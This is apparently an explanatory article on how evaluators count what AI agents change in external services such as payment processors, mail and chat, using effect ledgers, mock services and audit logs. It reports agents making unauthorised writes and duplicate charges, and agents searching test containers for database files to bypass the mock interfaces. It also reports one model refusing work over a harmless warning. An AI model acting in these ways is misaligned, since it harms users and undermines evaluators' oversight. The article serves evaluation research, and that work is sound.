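# Measuring what AI agents do to external services outside the sandbox

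## External effects and why a local comparison misses them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. Some of those tools connect it to mail providers, payment processors, code hosts and other services that run on other people's computers, so the agent can change things outside the machine it runs on. These changes are called external effects, and they include a charge on a customer's card, an email in a stranger's inbox or a record deleted from a company's database. Anyone who tests an agent needs to know which external effects the test caused and how many were unwanted. The standard way to find unwanted changes is to compare the test machine before and after the agent has worked on it. This comparison is good at finding altered files, but it doesn't show external effects such as a card charge.

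### Agents, tool calls and sandboxes

The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* uses the word "agent" broadly, for any system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach its goals. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents based on language models as a loop. The model produces only text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model its instructions and the history so far, checks the output for a request to use a tool, carries out that request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

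A tool call is one such request, made up of a tool's name and its arguments. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a schema of the inputs it accepts. A tool may do a calculation, query a database or call an outside service. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to finish. The tool-call log lists the requests the agent made during the run and the responses it received. The transcript is the full text record, which also includes the model's written reasoning.

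Agents write and execute code that nobody has reviewed, so evaluators confine them to a sandbox, an isolated machine or container whose contents the evaluator can inspect. But according to *Sandboxing*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to this part of its test framework Inspect, tool calls execute in the main evaluation process, and only work that needs isolation, such as a shell command, goes into the sandbox. A tool that sends email can therefore run entirely in the evaluation process and leave the sandbox unchanged.

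### Why evaluators compare states

An agent's own account is weak evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying the flight is booked. The outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking for the reservation shows whether the agent did the job, but not whether it also cancelled someone else's seat. To find that out, the evaluator needs a state diff, a list of the differences between a system's recorded state before and after the run.

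*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) records exactly what an agent changes in replicas of four workplace services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar). Each replica has its own relational database, and *Agent-Diff* copies the tables before and after every run. It then compares the copies, matching rows by primary key, to find which rows were added, deleted or changed. Each task lists the expected changes and a few fields to ignore, such as automatic timestamps. Any other change counts as a side effect, and the run scores zero however much of the task the agent finished. *ComplexMCP* (2026) applies the idea to nested configuration data, counting the elements that an agent changed but should have left unchanged.

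Unauthorised changes are common enough to justify the effort of measuring them. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks in a simulated workspace. They met the user's goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs, but 12.8% of those successful runs also contained a write the user had not authorised. Across all runs, 15.2% contained an unauthorised write, and 7.6% contained one that was visible outside the workspace.

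These rates do not apply to ordinary office work, because every task was designed to contain a trap. In 45 of the tasks, the instruction was deliberately ambiguous, and any write before a clarifying question counted as a violation. Without those tasks, the share of successful runs with a violation falls from 12.8% to 4.1%. The models also date from early 2026 and include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Still, even at 4.1%, about one successful run in 25 included a write that checking only the requested result would have missed.

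### Where the comparison stops

A diff of two sandbox snapshots can list only changes to what the snapshots record, which is files and, in more elaborate setups, running processes. When a request from the sandbox reaches an external service, the change happens in the provider's database, outside both snapshots. Guo and colleagues point out that the agent can read or alter this remote state only through the provider's interface. The evaluator usually has the same limitation.

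Guo and colleagues give the example of a data-cleaning agent that updates records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. Restoring the sandbox to its earlier state removes the report but leaves the database updates in place. They compared four systems that save and restore sandboxes (Podman, E2B, CubeSandbox and DeltaBox). All four capture local files and processes, but none captures the state of a remote service. These systems are designed to undo mistakes, but the same limit applies to measurement, because comparing snapshots cannot reveal changes to data that the snapshots do not contain. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) similarly observes that a filesystem snapshot cannot "un-send" a web request.

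Comparing snapshots of the sandbox cannot reliably detect external effects, however detailed the snapshots are. Let L be the state of everything inside the sandbox and R the state of everything in external services. A run takes (L₀, R₀) to (L₁, R₁), but the local diff depends only on L₀ and L₁. Two runs with the same L₀ and L₁ therefore produce the same diff, whatever they did to R. For example, an agent that charges a card once may leave the same sandbox state as one that charges it fifty times. L₁ sometimes holds a clue, such as a saved response or a line in a program's log, but only because a program happened to write it. The clue records what came back to the sandbox, which may be an error message for a write that succeeded.

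Even when an evaluator owns the remote database, comparing snapshots detects only the changes that the snapshots cover. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) used recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated consumer apps whose databases researchers can copy at any point. They sampled 200 episodes in which a block of the agent's code had failed after at least one write request, and compared database snapshots to check whether the write had taken effect. In 51 episodes the snapshots showed no trace of the write, but in 49 of these the request had reached the server.

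Some of those requests may have changed nothing, but in 20 of the 48 untraced episodes with a determinable outcome, the agent went on to do something harmful. In 15 of those 20, the harm followed writes to file, mail and payment apps, which the snapshots covered only in part. An empty diff is evidence of no change only in the tables it covers. Trofimov and Novikov also report that seven episodes were first labeled "harmless" because the diff was empty, when the writes had gone to tables outside the snapshots. Checks with known answers also showed that their tool skipped large tables, so every comparison of shopping carts came out empty.

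The comparison can also miss effects that occur after the run ends. Some bank payments take a while to confirm, and the payment company Stripe sends the customer's receipt only after confirmation, according to its guide *Receipts and paid invoices*. A second snapshot at the end of the run would be too early to capture that receipt, even if it included the processor's database.

### The invoice example

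Suppose a company's bookkeeper asks an agent to charge a customer $40 for an invoice and email them a confirmation. The agent sends the charge to the payment processor, and the request times out.

The agent now cannot tell whether the customer has paid. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that after a failed connection, the client may not know whether Stripe received or executed the request. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three cases after a timeout: the service never carried out the request, is still working on it, or has completed it but doesn't show the result yet. A retry can complete the task in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

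In the invoice case, the first charge has already gone through. The agent sends the request again without an idempotency key, an identifier that makes the processor carry out a charge only once even if the request is repeated, and the processor charges the card a second time. The agent then emails the confirmation, writes a short script that announces the payment in the company's team chat, runs the script, and deletes it. Finally, it adds a line to a notes file and stops. Meanwhile, the processor has emailed the customer a receipt for each charge because the company has automatic receipts switched on.

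| External effect | Cause | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| First $40 charge | The agent's first request, which timed out | Yes |
| Second $40 charge | The agent's retry | No |
| Confirmation email | The agent's email request | Yes |
| Team-chat post | A script that the agent wrote and ran | No |
| Receipt for the first charge | The payment processor, automatically | Yes |
| Receipt for the second charge | The payment processor, automatically | No |

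In total, the run had six external effects, three of them unwanted. The sandbox diff shows only an edited notes file, so a grader that relied on it would see a single harmless edit. The diff omits even the script, which existed in neither snapshot. The usual measure of this shortfall is recall, the share of true effects that a measurement records, and here it is zero out of six.

The second charge is unwanted because the customer owed $40 only once. The chat post did no damage, and a colleague might even have found it useful, but the bookkeeper never asked for it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* treats unauthorised writes like this as violations regardless of severity. One example is an agent that should only reply to a customer but also comments on a linked internal ticket.

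The two receipts are downstream effects, meaning external effects the agent did not request directly. The first is fine because the company wants customers to have a receipt for a real payment. The second confirms a payment that should not exist.

Duplicates like this one also occur in experiments. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) planted a similar fault in AppWorld tasks by making a write return the same server error whether or not it had taken effect. An agent could err by repeating a write that had succeeded or abandoning one that had not. Of the 16 models tested, the weaker ones failed 34% of the tasks they had passed without the fault. Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that arose in the agents' own code rather than planted ones. Of the 30 harmful recoveries that followed a confirmed partial failure, 20 repeated an effect that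 had already happened.

### Substitutes for the real consequences

Testing an agent on live services, where an evaluator could ask every provider and recipient what happened, has two drawbacks according to Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) in *CLAWSBENCH*: mistakes on real accounts may be irreversible, and the test is hard to reproduce. Evaluators also cannot count on reversing an agent's mistakes afterwards, since the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

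So evaluators use three main kinds of substitute. A mock service imitates an external service's interface and keeps its own state, so writes don't reach anyone and the evaluator can compare that state before and after a run. Recorded traffic is a saved copy of the network exchanges between the agent's side and external services. The evaluator can search it for writes or replay it later in place of the live service. A tool-call log records the agent's requests and the responses to them, and the evaluator can use these to infer what changed.

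Test services, recorded traffic and tool-call logs can all undercount external effects. Pysklo and colleagues left notifications out of their service replicas as irrelevant for evaluation. That is reasonable for testing whether the agent finished the task, but a mock payment service built the same way would send no receipts. A provider's own test version may have the same gap. Stripe, for example, states that test payments do not trigger automatic receipt emails. Recorded traffic omits anything sent directly between a provider and third parties. A tool-call log may contain the command that started a script but none of the requests the script sent.

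Traffic and logs can also overcount, because they record requests, and a service may receive a request without changing anything. A disallowed write request may produce no new change if the provider recognises it as a repeat, so *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), which describes a way of grading agents against mock providers, tallies requests and changes separately. Overcounted effects and missed ones can cancel out, leaving a correct total made up of the wrong items. To find out how good a substitute is, an evaluator has to check it effect by effect against an effect ledger, a complete record of what the services carried out, stored where the agent cannot reach it.

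## Deciding which effects to count and where to count them

The invoice run had six external effects, but an evaluator could correctly report four or nine for the same run. The number depends on what counts as one effect and on where the evaluator collects the records. The evaluator needs to make both choices before the first run, because some records last only a month and some places for collecting them, such as an inbox set up to catch the agent's mail, must exist before the agent starts.

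### What counts as one effect

An evaluator can count the requests an agent attempted, the requests that reached a service, the writes that services carried out, or the people and systems affected. In the invoice run, the agent attempted four requests: two charges, one email and one chat post. All four reached their services, which carried out six writes because the payment processor added two receipts. If eight colleagues read the team chat, the run affected nine people, including the customer.

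The table compares this run with two harmless variants, in which the customer pays only once. In one, the first charge request gets lost on its way to the processor. In the other, the agent puts the same idempotency key on both charge requests.

| Unit | As it happened | First request lost | Same key on both requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests attempted | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Requests delivered | 4 | 3 | 4 |
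| Writes carried out | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| People reached | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Only counting writes distinguishes the double charge from both variants. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a physical invocation (sending a request), a committed mutation (a lasting change on the remote service) and a semantic effect (the result the task calls for, such as notifying an engineer). They let a write succeed, dropped the response, and had the agent's software send the request again. In five workflows where nothing blocked a repeat, all 400 trials produced a duplicate. No trial of a database migration did, because the database rejected the second attempt. An evaluator counting requests would have found repeats in the migration as well as in the five workflows.

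Writes carried out are therefore the best main unit for external effects. Attempts should still have their own column, because an agent can take a bad risk without causing damage. *RetryBench* scores the decision to retry separately from the resulting effects. In one condition, 41 simulated outcomes for GPT-5.6 Luna ended with exactly one effect and a completed task, but 11 of these followed retries the agent had no good grounds to make. These retries did no damage only because the original request happened to have failed.

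"Attempt" also needs a definition, because many software libraries resend failed requests without telling the agent. With a limit of three retries, one tool call can produce four network requests. Messages with several recipients raise a similar problem, since an email to fifty addresses is one request and one item in the sent folder but reaches fifty inboxes. Recording the email as one write with fifty recipients preserves both numbers.

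### The effect ledger

An effect ledger holds two counts for each effect that a task requires. The first, *x*, is the number of times the effect was carried out during the run, including any that someone later undid. The second, *l*, is the number still in place at the end. The notation comes from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which introduced LIMBO, a benchmark of how agents recover from failed writes.

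Let *r* be the number of times the task requires the effect. The task succeeds if every *l* reaches its *r* and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. It succeeds exactly once if those conditions hold and no *x* exceeds its *r*. Any excess of *x* over *r* is a duplicate. For an effect that nobody asked for, such as the team-chat post, the evaluator can set *r* to zero and use the same table.

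Both counts are necessary because different histories can end in the same state. If a customer owes one payment and the agent charges the card once, *x* = 1 and *l* = 1. If the agent charges the card twice and refunds one charge, *x* = 2 and *l* = 1. A check of the final state measures only *l*, so it gives both runs the same score.

Li's grading still counts the refunded double charge as two charges, and the way refunds work supports this. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the customer sees the credit about 5 to 10 business days after the refund, and the company doesn't get back the processing fee on the original payment. A very early refund can instead go through as a reversal, which removes the charge from the customer's statement. The statement then shows one payment although the processor made two charges. The refund is also a new external effect and can trigger another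 email to the customer. An agent that noticed its mistake in the invoice run and refunded the second charge would have raised the total from six effects to seven or eight.

Refunds can also fail. Stripe warns that a bank may take up to 30 days to return a refund it couldn't process. When that happens, *l* goes back up to 2. A ledger therefore needs a stated closing time, because *l* is correct only as of that time.

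Any list of completed actions kept by the software around the agent is no substitute for a separate ledger. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) ran an agent's captured requests against a test service that stored its own record of effects. In one experiment, Xu crashed the agent's software after a write had taken effect but before the software could note its completion. With the step that checks the service switched off, the software could not determine the outcome in any of 100 such cases, although the service's record contained the effects.

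### Classes of writes

How hard a write is to count depends on whether anyone can reverse it, whether repeating it adds another effect, and whether the service offers a read-back. A read-back is a query that shows whether the write took effect.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count a change as reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. They sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. A write is compensable if a further action can make up for it with a limited and known loss, as a refund may do for a payment.

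A ledger works better if it applies the strict test to email and counts a message to an outsider as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do even when the sender can delete the stored copy. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but the correction is one more email and leaves the first one in the recipient's inbox. Similarly, deleting a public post does not make people who have read it forget what it said.

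Database rows are easier to restore, but undoing a change can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table, someone else added a row to it, and a simple undo then deleted the whole table. This destroyed the other person's work, but a state diff would have been empty because the database matched its original state exactly.

Repeating a write adds an effect if each request creates something new, as sending an email does. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" twice has the same result as setting it once. For some writes, the result of repeating them depends on the service. For example, a payment request is safe to repeat if the processor honours its idempotency key. The table applies all three properties to four common writes. Its read-back column draws partly on simulated services that Li modelled on real ones. In the simulated services, a search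 of sent mail lagged by 120 seconds, one social platform's list of posts lagged by 180 seconds, and another platform had no such list.

| Write | Can anyone reverse it? | Does a repeat add an effect? | Read-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | No, though a correction can follow | Yes | Sent folder, sometimes late |
| Card payment | A refund can compensate for it | Yes, unless the request reuses its key | List of charges, usually immediate |
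| New database row | Yes, if nobody has seen or used it | Yes for a plain insert, no for an "insert or update" | Query, usually immediate |
| Public post | The author can delete it, but readers may remember it | Yes, unless the platform accepts a key | Immediate, late or missing |

Evaluators cannot rely entirely on tools' own labels to assign these classes. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a tool's developer attach four hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. But the hints may be wrong, and under the protocol, software should distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. None of the hints covers compensation.

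When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their five classes, the result differed from their own label for 118 of 481 tools. Their labels were drafts, so this is not an error rate for the hints. Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 tools with an AI assistant's help and rated 148, and only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels. Classifying writes takes judgment, so an evaluator should record the reason for each classification.

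The class can also depend on what the agent puts in the call, so the tool's name is not always enough to determine it. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) treats creating a calendar event as reversible, but rates it as more severe if the event includes an external participant, who may get an invitation.

### Four places to count

The agent's own log is the easiest record to get, but it is incomplete. In the invoice run, it contains two charge requests, an email request and the command that ran the script. It omits the script's request to the chat service and the processor's two receipts, and it doesn't show whether the first charge went through. An agent's belief about its own actions is no more reliable. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent with no tool for deleting email disabled its email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the information was gone. The log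 of such a run can show that the client is off, but finding out whether the message is still there requires checking the mailbox.

The network edge of the sandbox is the point where its traffic leaves for the outside world. An evaluator can stop requests there, which is called interception, or record them. A recorder there captures the script's chat post, which the agent's log omits, but what else it captures depends on where the tools run. If the charge and email tools run in the evaluation process, as tools in Inspect do by default, their requests never cross the sandbox's edge, and the recorder captures only one of the invoice run's four requests. If all the tools run inside the sandbox, it captures all four. It doesn't capture the processor's receipts in either case.

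The receiving service can record which writes it carried out, however the agent made the request, so it is also the best place to compare different agents. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebTrap Farm, a set of test webpages that measures whether web-browsing agents take unsafe actions, such as submitting sensitive information. Earlier benchmarks often relied on each agent's logs or on special connections to its software. Those logs differ in format and content, which can bias a comparison, and commercial agents may not expose their internal steps.

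WebTrap Farm puts a script on each webpage that monitors the buttons, form fields and download links that matter for the task, and sends a record of each click or submission to the evaluators' server. This let Wu and colleagues test six open-source agent setups and two commercial agents in the same way. With GPT-4o as the model in both, Agent-E avoided the unsafe action in 83.79% of the attacks that counted, and Skyvern 2.0 in 42.89%. If the data had come from each program's own log, part of that gap might have come from differences in logging.

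WebTrap Farm's scripts record that an agent triggered a download but do not confirm that the file arrived. In the terms used above, this is closer to a request delivered than to a write carried out. The scripts also cover only the evaluators' own pages, so they would not record anything an agent posted on a different website.

Some consequences show up only among the people and systems beyond the service. Xu notes that a write recorded at the target does not prove any loss further downstream. A mail provider can confirm that it sent a message, but the recipient knows whether it caused confusion. In the invoice run, the customer sees two charges and three emails but doesn't know about the chat post. People also notice some effects late or not at all, so their reports are better used to supplement a ledger than as its basis.

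### Records that can fill a ledger

Most evaluators can't look inside a provider's database, so they need other records of what the service did. For workplace software, the most useful record is often the audit log, a list of events that the provider keeps for a customer's administrators. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced that programs can now fetch Gmail events through an interface for administrators, so an evaluator can collect them automatically after each run.

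Audit logs take time to fill. Google lists a delay of a couple of minutes for Gmail and Drive events, but up to a couple of hours for Calendar. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* gives a typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes for its main services, with no guarantee. A script that reads the log as soon as the agent stops may find nothing. Reading it several hours later and again the next day is safer.

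Google warns that in rare cases its systems may not report an event, and Microsoft notes that mailbox events may be missing from its logs for some users. The records also expire. Google keeps most of them for six months, but its email log search covers only 30 days. Microsoft's standard retention period is 180 days. An evaluator who wants to recheck a result a year later has to save a copy.

A sent folder is quicker to check but easier to misread. According to Microsoft, when a program asks its mail service to send a message, the service saves a draft, returns a success code, and does most of the work afterward. It moves the message to Sent Items before it checks the recipients' addresses, so a message to a mistyped address can appear there even though it was never delivered. The failure notice reaches the sender's inbox later. The folder can also omit mail that was sent, because Microsoft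 lets a program send a message without saving a copy. And an agent with full access to the mailbox can delete the copy, so a sent folder alone doesn't meet the definition of a ledger.

A test recipient is an inbox, phone number or account that the evaluator owns and uses in place of the customer's. It records what arrived, including automatic messages that the agent never requested. If each run has its own address, the evaluator can tell which run caused a late message. A test recipient receives only messages addressed to it, so if the agent writes to a real person by mistake, the evaluator needs the mail provider's audit log to find the message.

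Using several records can lead to counting the same effect twice. A confirmation email may appear in the sent folder, the audit log and the test inbox, but these are three pieces of evidence for one effect. But a charge and its receipt are two effects, even though they share a payment number.

### The completed invoice ledger

Suppose the evaluator runs the invoice task on live services with its own customer account, card and inbox, and closes the ledger the next day. By then nobody has refunded a charge or deleted the chat post, so *l* equals *x* in every row.

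| Effect | Required (*r*) | Carried out (*x*) | Still standing (*l*) | Who it reached | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 charge | 1 | 2 | 2 | Customer | Processor's list of charges |
| Confirmation email | 1 | 1 | 1 | Customer | Test inbox |
| Payment receipt | 1 | 2 | 2 | Customer | Test inbox |
| Team-chat post | 0 | 1 | 1 | Eight colleagues | Chat service's message history |
| **Total** | **3** | **6** | **6** | **Nine people** | |

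## Testing against mock services and provider test modes

The live-service ledger for the invoice run drew on three separate records and took a day to close. With mock services, the evaluator owns the databases that the agent writes to and can read them as soon as the run ends. The agent also can't charge or email a real person by mistake if all its requests go to the mocks. But a mock does only what someone has programmed it to do.

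### Building a stateful mock

A useful mock is stateful, which means that each write affects the replies to later requests. If an agent posts a message and then lists the channel's messages, the new one should appear. A simpler program that answers every request with "success" would mislead an agent that checks its own work, and it would leave the evaluator with no data to compare. Building and using a stateful mock takes six steps:

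1. Copy the interface. The mock should accept the same requests as the real service and return replies in the same format, including errors. Pysklo and colleagues worked from the providers' published specifications, then sent identical requests to the real services and compared the replies. They also had a language model send invalid and borderline requests to the real services, to find errors that the documentation omits.
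2. Put a database behind it. Each type of object, such as a user, channel or message, gets its own table, and each write adds, changes or deletes rows.
3. Load seed data. The database needs the customers and invoices that the task mentions, plus similar ones that the agent should leave alone. If the mock contains only one customer, the agent can't email the wrong one.
4. Take a snapshot of every table. Each run should start from the same seed data, so that differences between runs come from the agents.
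5. Run the agent, with its requests redirected to the mock. *Agent-Diff* rewrites the address of each outgoing request, so a message meant for Slack goes to the replica and the agent's code needs no changes.
6. Take a second snapshot and compare it with the first.

The comparison is trustworthy only if the agent can't reach the database except through the interface. In tests by Li and colleagues, some agents searched the machine's settings for the mocks' addresses, looked for a program that could open the database files, and then tried to open them through Python. Li and colleagues had left the database program out of the container, restricted the files to the administrator account, and run the agents under a less privileged account. No agent got past these barriers in 7,224 runs. Some agents sent requests straight to a mock's address instead of using the tools they were meant to use, but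 the mock could still record the writes because it counts them when they arrive.

The final snapshot gives only *l*, the number of effects that remain. To get *x*, the number of effects carried out, the evaluator can have the mock record each completed write on its own line in a separate append-only log.

### Failing every unexplained change

In *Agent-Diff*, a change is unexplained if the task's author has neither listed it as expected nor marked it as ignorable. Pysklo and colleagues write each expected change as an assertion that gives the type of change (added, deleted or updated), the table, the values that identify the row and the expected number of such rows. If the diff contains any unexplained change, the agent fails the task and scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the number of assertions that hold, and the agent passes only if all of them do.

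Suppose the invoice task runs on mocks of the payment processor, the mail provider and the team chat, and the processor mock sends receipts. The evaluator writes three assertions: one new $40 charge, one new confirmation email and one new receipt. The evaluator ignores only one field, the time the customer's record last changed. The agent again charges the card twice and posts in the chat.

| Change in the databases | Rule that applies | Result |
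|---|---|---|
| Two $40 charges added | Expect one | Assertion fails |
| One confirmation email added | Expect one | Assertion holds |
| Two receipts added | Expect one | Assertion fails |
| Customer record's "last changed" time updated | Ignore | No effect on the score |
| One chat message added | None | Unexplained, so the task scores zero |

The chat message alone reduces the score to zero. Without it, the run would still fail because the numbers of charges and receipts are wrong. The rule's main advantage over a list of forbidden actions is that the evaluator didn't need to foresee the chat message.

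The rule can also raise false alarms, because a task's author may overlook side effects of doing the task correctly, such as a draft that the mail provider saves before sending. Running a known correct solution first helps find these, since any unexplained change in that run points to a missing assertion or a field that the evaluator should ignore. Li and colleagues include a reference solution with each task, which makes this check easy.

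More seriously, the rule can't detect effects that the mock doesn't store, such as the notifications missing from the *Agent-Diff* replicas.

### How closely five mocks matched the real services

In April 2026, Li and colleagues released *CLAWSBENCH*, which contains mocks of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. Together the mocks have 198 routes, each of which handles one kind of request. To check the mocks, Li and colleagues recorded 169 pairs of requests and replies from real accounts, and wrote 328 automated tests that compare the structure of the mocks' replies with the recordings. They found 11 recurring classes of bug and fixed them all before testing any agents. They also documented 65 surprising behaviours of the real interfaces.

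Most of the bug classes concern the form of a reply. In one, the mock returned an empty value for a field that the real service leaves out. A bug like this might confuse an agent, but it doesn't change what a write does. In a rarer class, which matters more for counting effects, the mock used the wrong rule for how a write changes the stored data. For example, a mock might delete a folder but keep its files, when the real service would delete both. If the folder held 20 files, the diff would show one deletion instead of 21.

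Li and colleagues deliberately left one difference that can change the outcome of a write. Google handles document permissions through the Drive interface, but the mock accepts them through the Docs interface to make things simpler for the agent. An agent that sends a permission change to the Docs address therefore shares the document in the mock, while the same request to Google should fail, so the mock would overcount shared documents.

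A mock may also lack part of the interface. Pysklo and colleagues argue that a replica needs to match the real service only on the requests that the benchmark's tasks exercise. Given one of those requests and the same starting state, the replica must produce the same reply and new state as the real service. This is a sensible standard for judging whether an agent finished a task, because the task's author knows roughly which requests are needed. It is less suited to counting unwanted effects, because an agent that goes wrong may send requests nobody expected.

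The mocks in *CLAWSBENCH* implement 189 of the 248 methods in the real interfaces of its five services. Slack accounts for most of the missing methods, with only 45 of its 83 implemented. If an agent tries to write data through a missing method, the mock can't carry out the write, although the real service might have. The Gmail mock has 62 routes but only 33 recorded exchanges, so at least 29 routes had no recording to check against.

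Mocks also go out of date. In July 2025, the file-storage service Box added methods for organising content into "hubs", so a replica built from an earlier specification would reject requests that the real service now accepts. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by making or refreshing all their recordings within two weeks of their tests.

### What agents did in the mocks

*CLAWSBENCH* has 20 tasks that measure ordinary success and 24 that measure safety. Each safety task gives the agent a chance to do harm, such as forwarding confidential figures or removing a protected user from a channel. Harmful actions earn negative points, and a run counts as unsafe if its total is below zero. The table shows results for six models in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each model received written guides to the services and ten general rules, five of them about safety.

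| Model | Successful runs (ordinary tasks) | Unsafe runs (safety tasks) | 95% interval for unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 8–40% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 10–38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 3–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 3–27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 0–15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 11–35% |

Across all four harnesses, success rates with the guides and rules ranged from 39% to 64%, and unsafe rates from 7% to 33%. The intervals are too wide to rank most of the models on safety. The safety tasks were meant to provoke violations, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. Stronger models have also come out since the tests.

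Without the guides and rules, the same six models in OpenClaw succeeded in 0–8% of ordinary runs and were unsafe in 0–4% of safety runs. They looked safe mainly because they couldn't work out how to use the services. An evaluator who reports a low number of unwanted effects should therefore also report how much of the work the agent did.

The share of unsafe runs also doesn't measure how many effects each run caused. In one task, a legal document forbids changing client contracts until the clients have been notified. GLM-5 in OpenClaw changed at least one contract in 10 of 15 runs, and changed all five contracts in 7 of those runs. That makes at least 38 unwanted changes, but the unsafe rate counts only the runs. An evaluator can count the changes in the mock's database and report both numbers.

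Details of a mock can also affect the results. The mocks displayed a warning that authentication was disabled, and GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw refused to act because of it in 39 runs across 21 tasks, which partly explains its low unsafe rate. In Codex, OpenAI's own harness, the same model saw the warning and continued. Such warnings are easy to remove, but agents may also behave differently simply because they suspect a simulation.

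### Services simulated by a language model

Building a mock by hand takes time, so some researchers have used a language model to simulate the service. *ToolEmu*, introduced by Ruan, Dong and colleagues in 2023, is an influential early example. It gave GPT-4 a tool's description and the agent's request, and GPT-4 generated a reply the tool might have returned. *ToolEmu* could therefore test agents on 144 tasks with 311 tools without anyone programming each tool. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified would also have been failures outside the simulation.

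*ToolEmu* had no database behind its tools, so an evaluator could not compare snapshots and had to judge the run from its transcript. Another approach is to ask a language model to predict both the tool's reply and the new contents of a database. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 400 tool calls from 167 small programmed environments, such as a system for managing equipment loans. For each call, it gave a model the current data, the request and the tool's source code, then compared the model's predictions with the result of running the code.

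The seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly predicted the state for 99–100% of the 100 calls that left the data unchanged. For the 300 calls that changed something, they got the whole new state right only 10–23% of the time. Accuracy generally fell as the number of changes grew, from 36–72% with one change to 4% or lower with five. It partly recovered for some larger updates that repeated one simple pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

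For calls with at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50–64% of the cases where they predicted the wrong state. Neither the agent nor an evaluator who read only the transcript would notice the error. An evaluator who compared snapshots would see the wrong changes and attribute them to the agent.

These errors can make a count too low or too high. When models wrongly predicted the result of a call that should have made at least three changes, including adding a new item, they left the item out 68–79% of the time. This is a serious weakness for counting external effects, because charges, emails and posts are all new records. Four models also rejected a valid request to add three wildlife observations because they invented rules that were not in the code. When asked for an analysis of one company's shares, DeepSeek-V3.2 recorded a second analysis for a company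 that nobody had mentioned.

The scoring is stricter than an evaluator counting effects would need. A prediction counts as wrong even if the only error is a timestamp, which a model can't know without running the code. GPT-5.4 failed on 202 of the 250 calls that made at least three changes, but only 28% of those failures involved a timestamp or another value created when the code ran, which leaves about 145 that did not. Liu and colleagues ran these tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, so these models might do better with it on, and newer models might do better too. But each test covered a single call with the correct starting data. In a longer run, the simulator would have to work from its own earlier mistakes.

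A more reliable approach is to have a language model write the mock's code once, then run that code for every request. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, did this for apps such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace suite Lark. They set up test accounts on the real services and made successful calls to each tool. A language model then altered those calls in ways that should cause errors, such as by leaving out a required field. They sent the altered calls to the real services too, then gave all the calls and replies to a language model, which wrote a Python program to imitate each tool.

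To check the programs, Wang and colleagues took 50 real calls to Lark's 14 tools, half successful and half failed. They reconstructed the data that existed before each call and compared the simulated result with the real one. They also tested programs that a model had written from the documentation alone.

| How the simulator was built | Real successes it accepted | Real failures it rejected | Agreement |
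|---|---|---|---|
| From documentation alone | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| From real calls and replies | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

The simulator built from documentation rejected 13 calls that had succeeded in the real app. If the calls had been payments or messages, a count based on this simulator would have missed more than half of the successful ones. The simulator also accepted 8 calls that had failed, which would have added effects to the count that never happened. Recording real calls nearly eliminated both errors. However, the test covered only 50 calls to one app, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The test also compared only the outcomes and wording of the replies, not the stored data afterwards. *EnvSimBench* shows why checking the stored data matters, although its models predicted each result directly instead of writing code.

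### Provider test modes and captured mail

Some providers offer a test mode, which runs on their own systems and uses much of the same software as the live service, so it avoids many of the errors found in mock services. Stripe's testing documentation describes separate keys for test and live use. Payments made with test keys create charges and customers in Stripe's database, but the card networks don't process them and no money moves. Special card numbers produce specific outcomes, such as a declined payment, a dispute or a block by Stripe's fraud checks.

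In the invoice run, Stripe's test mode would record both $40 charges but send neither receipt. An evaluator can add one receipt to the ledger for each successful charge, but only if the company's live account sends receipts automatically. Giving the agent an environment with test keys and no live ones also helps, because an agent that finds a live key in an old settings file can make a real charge.

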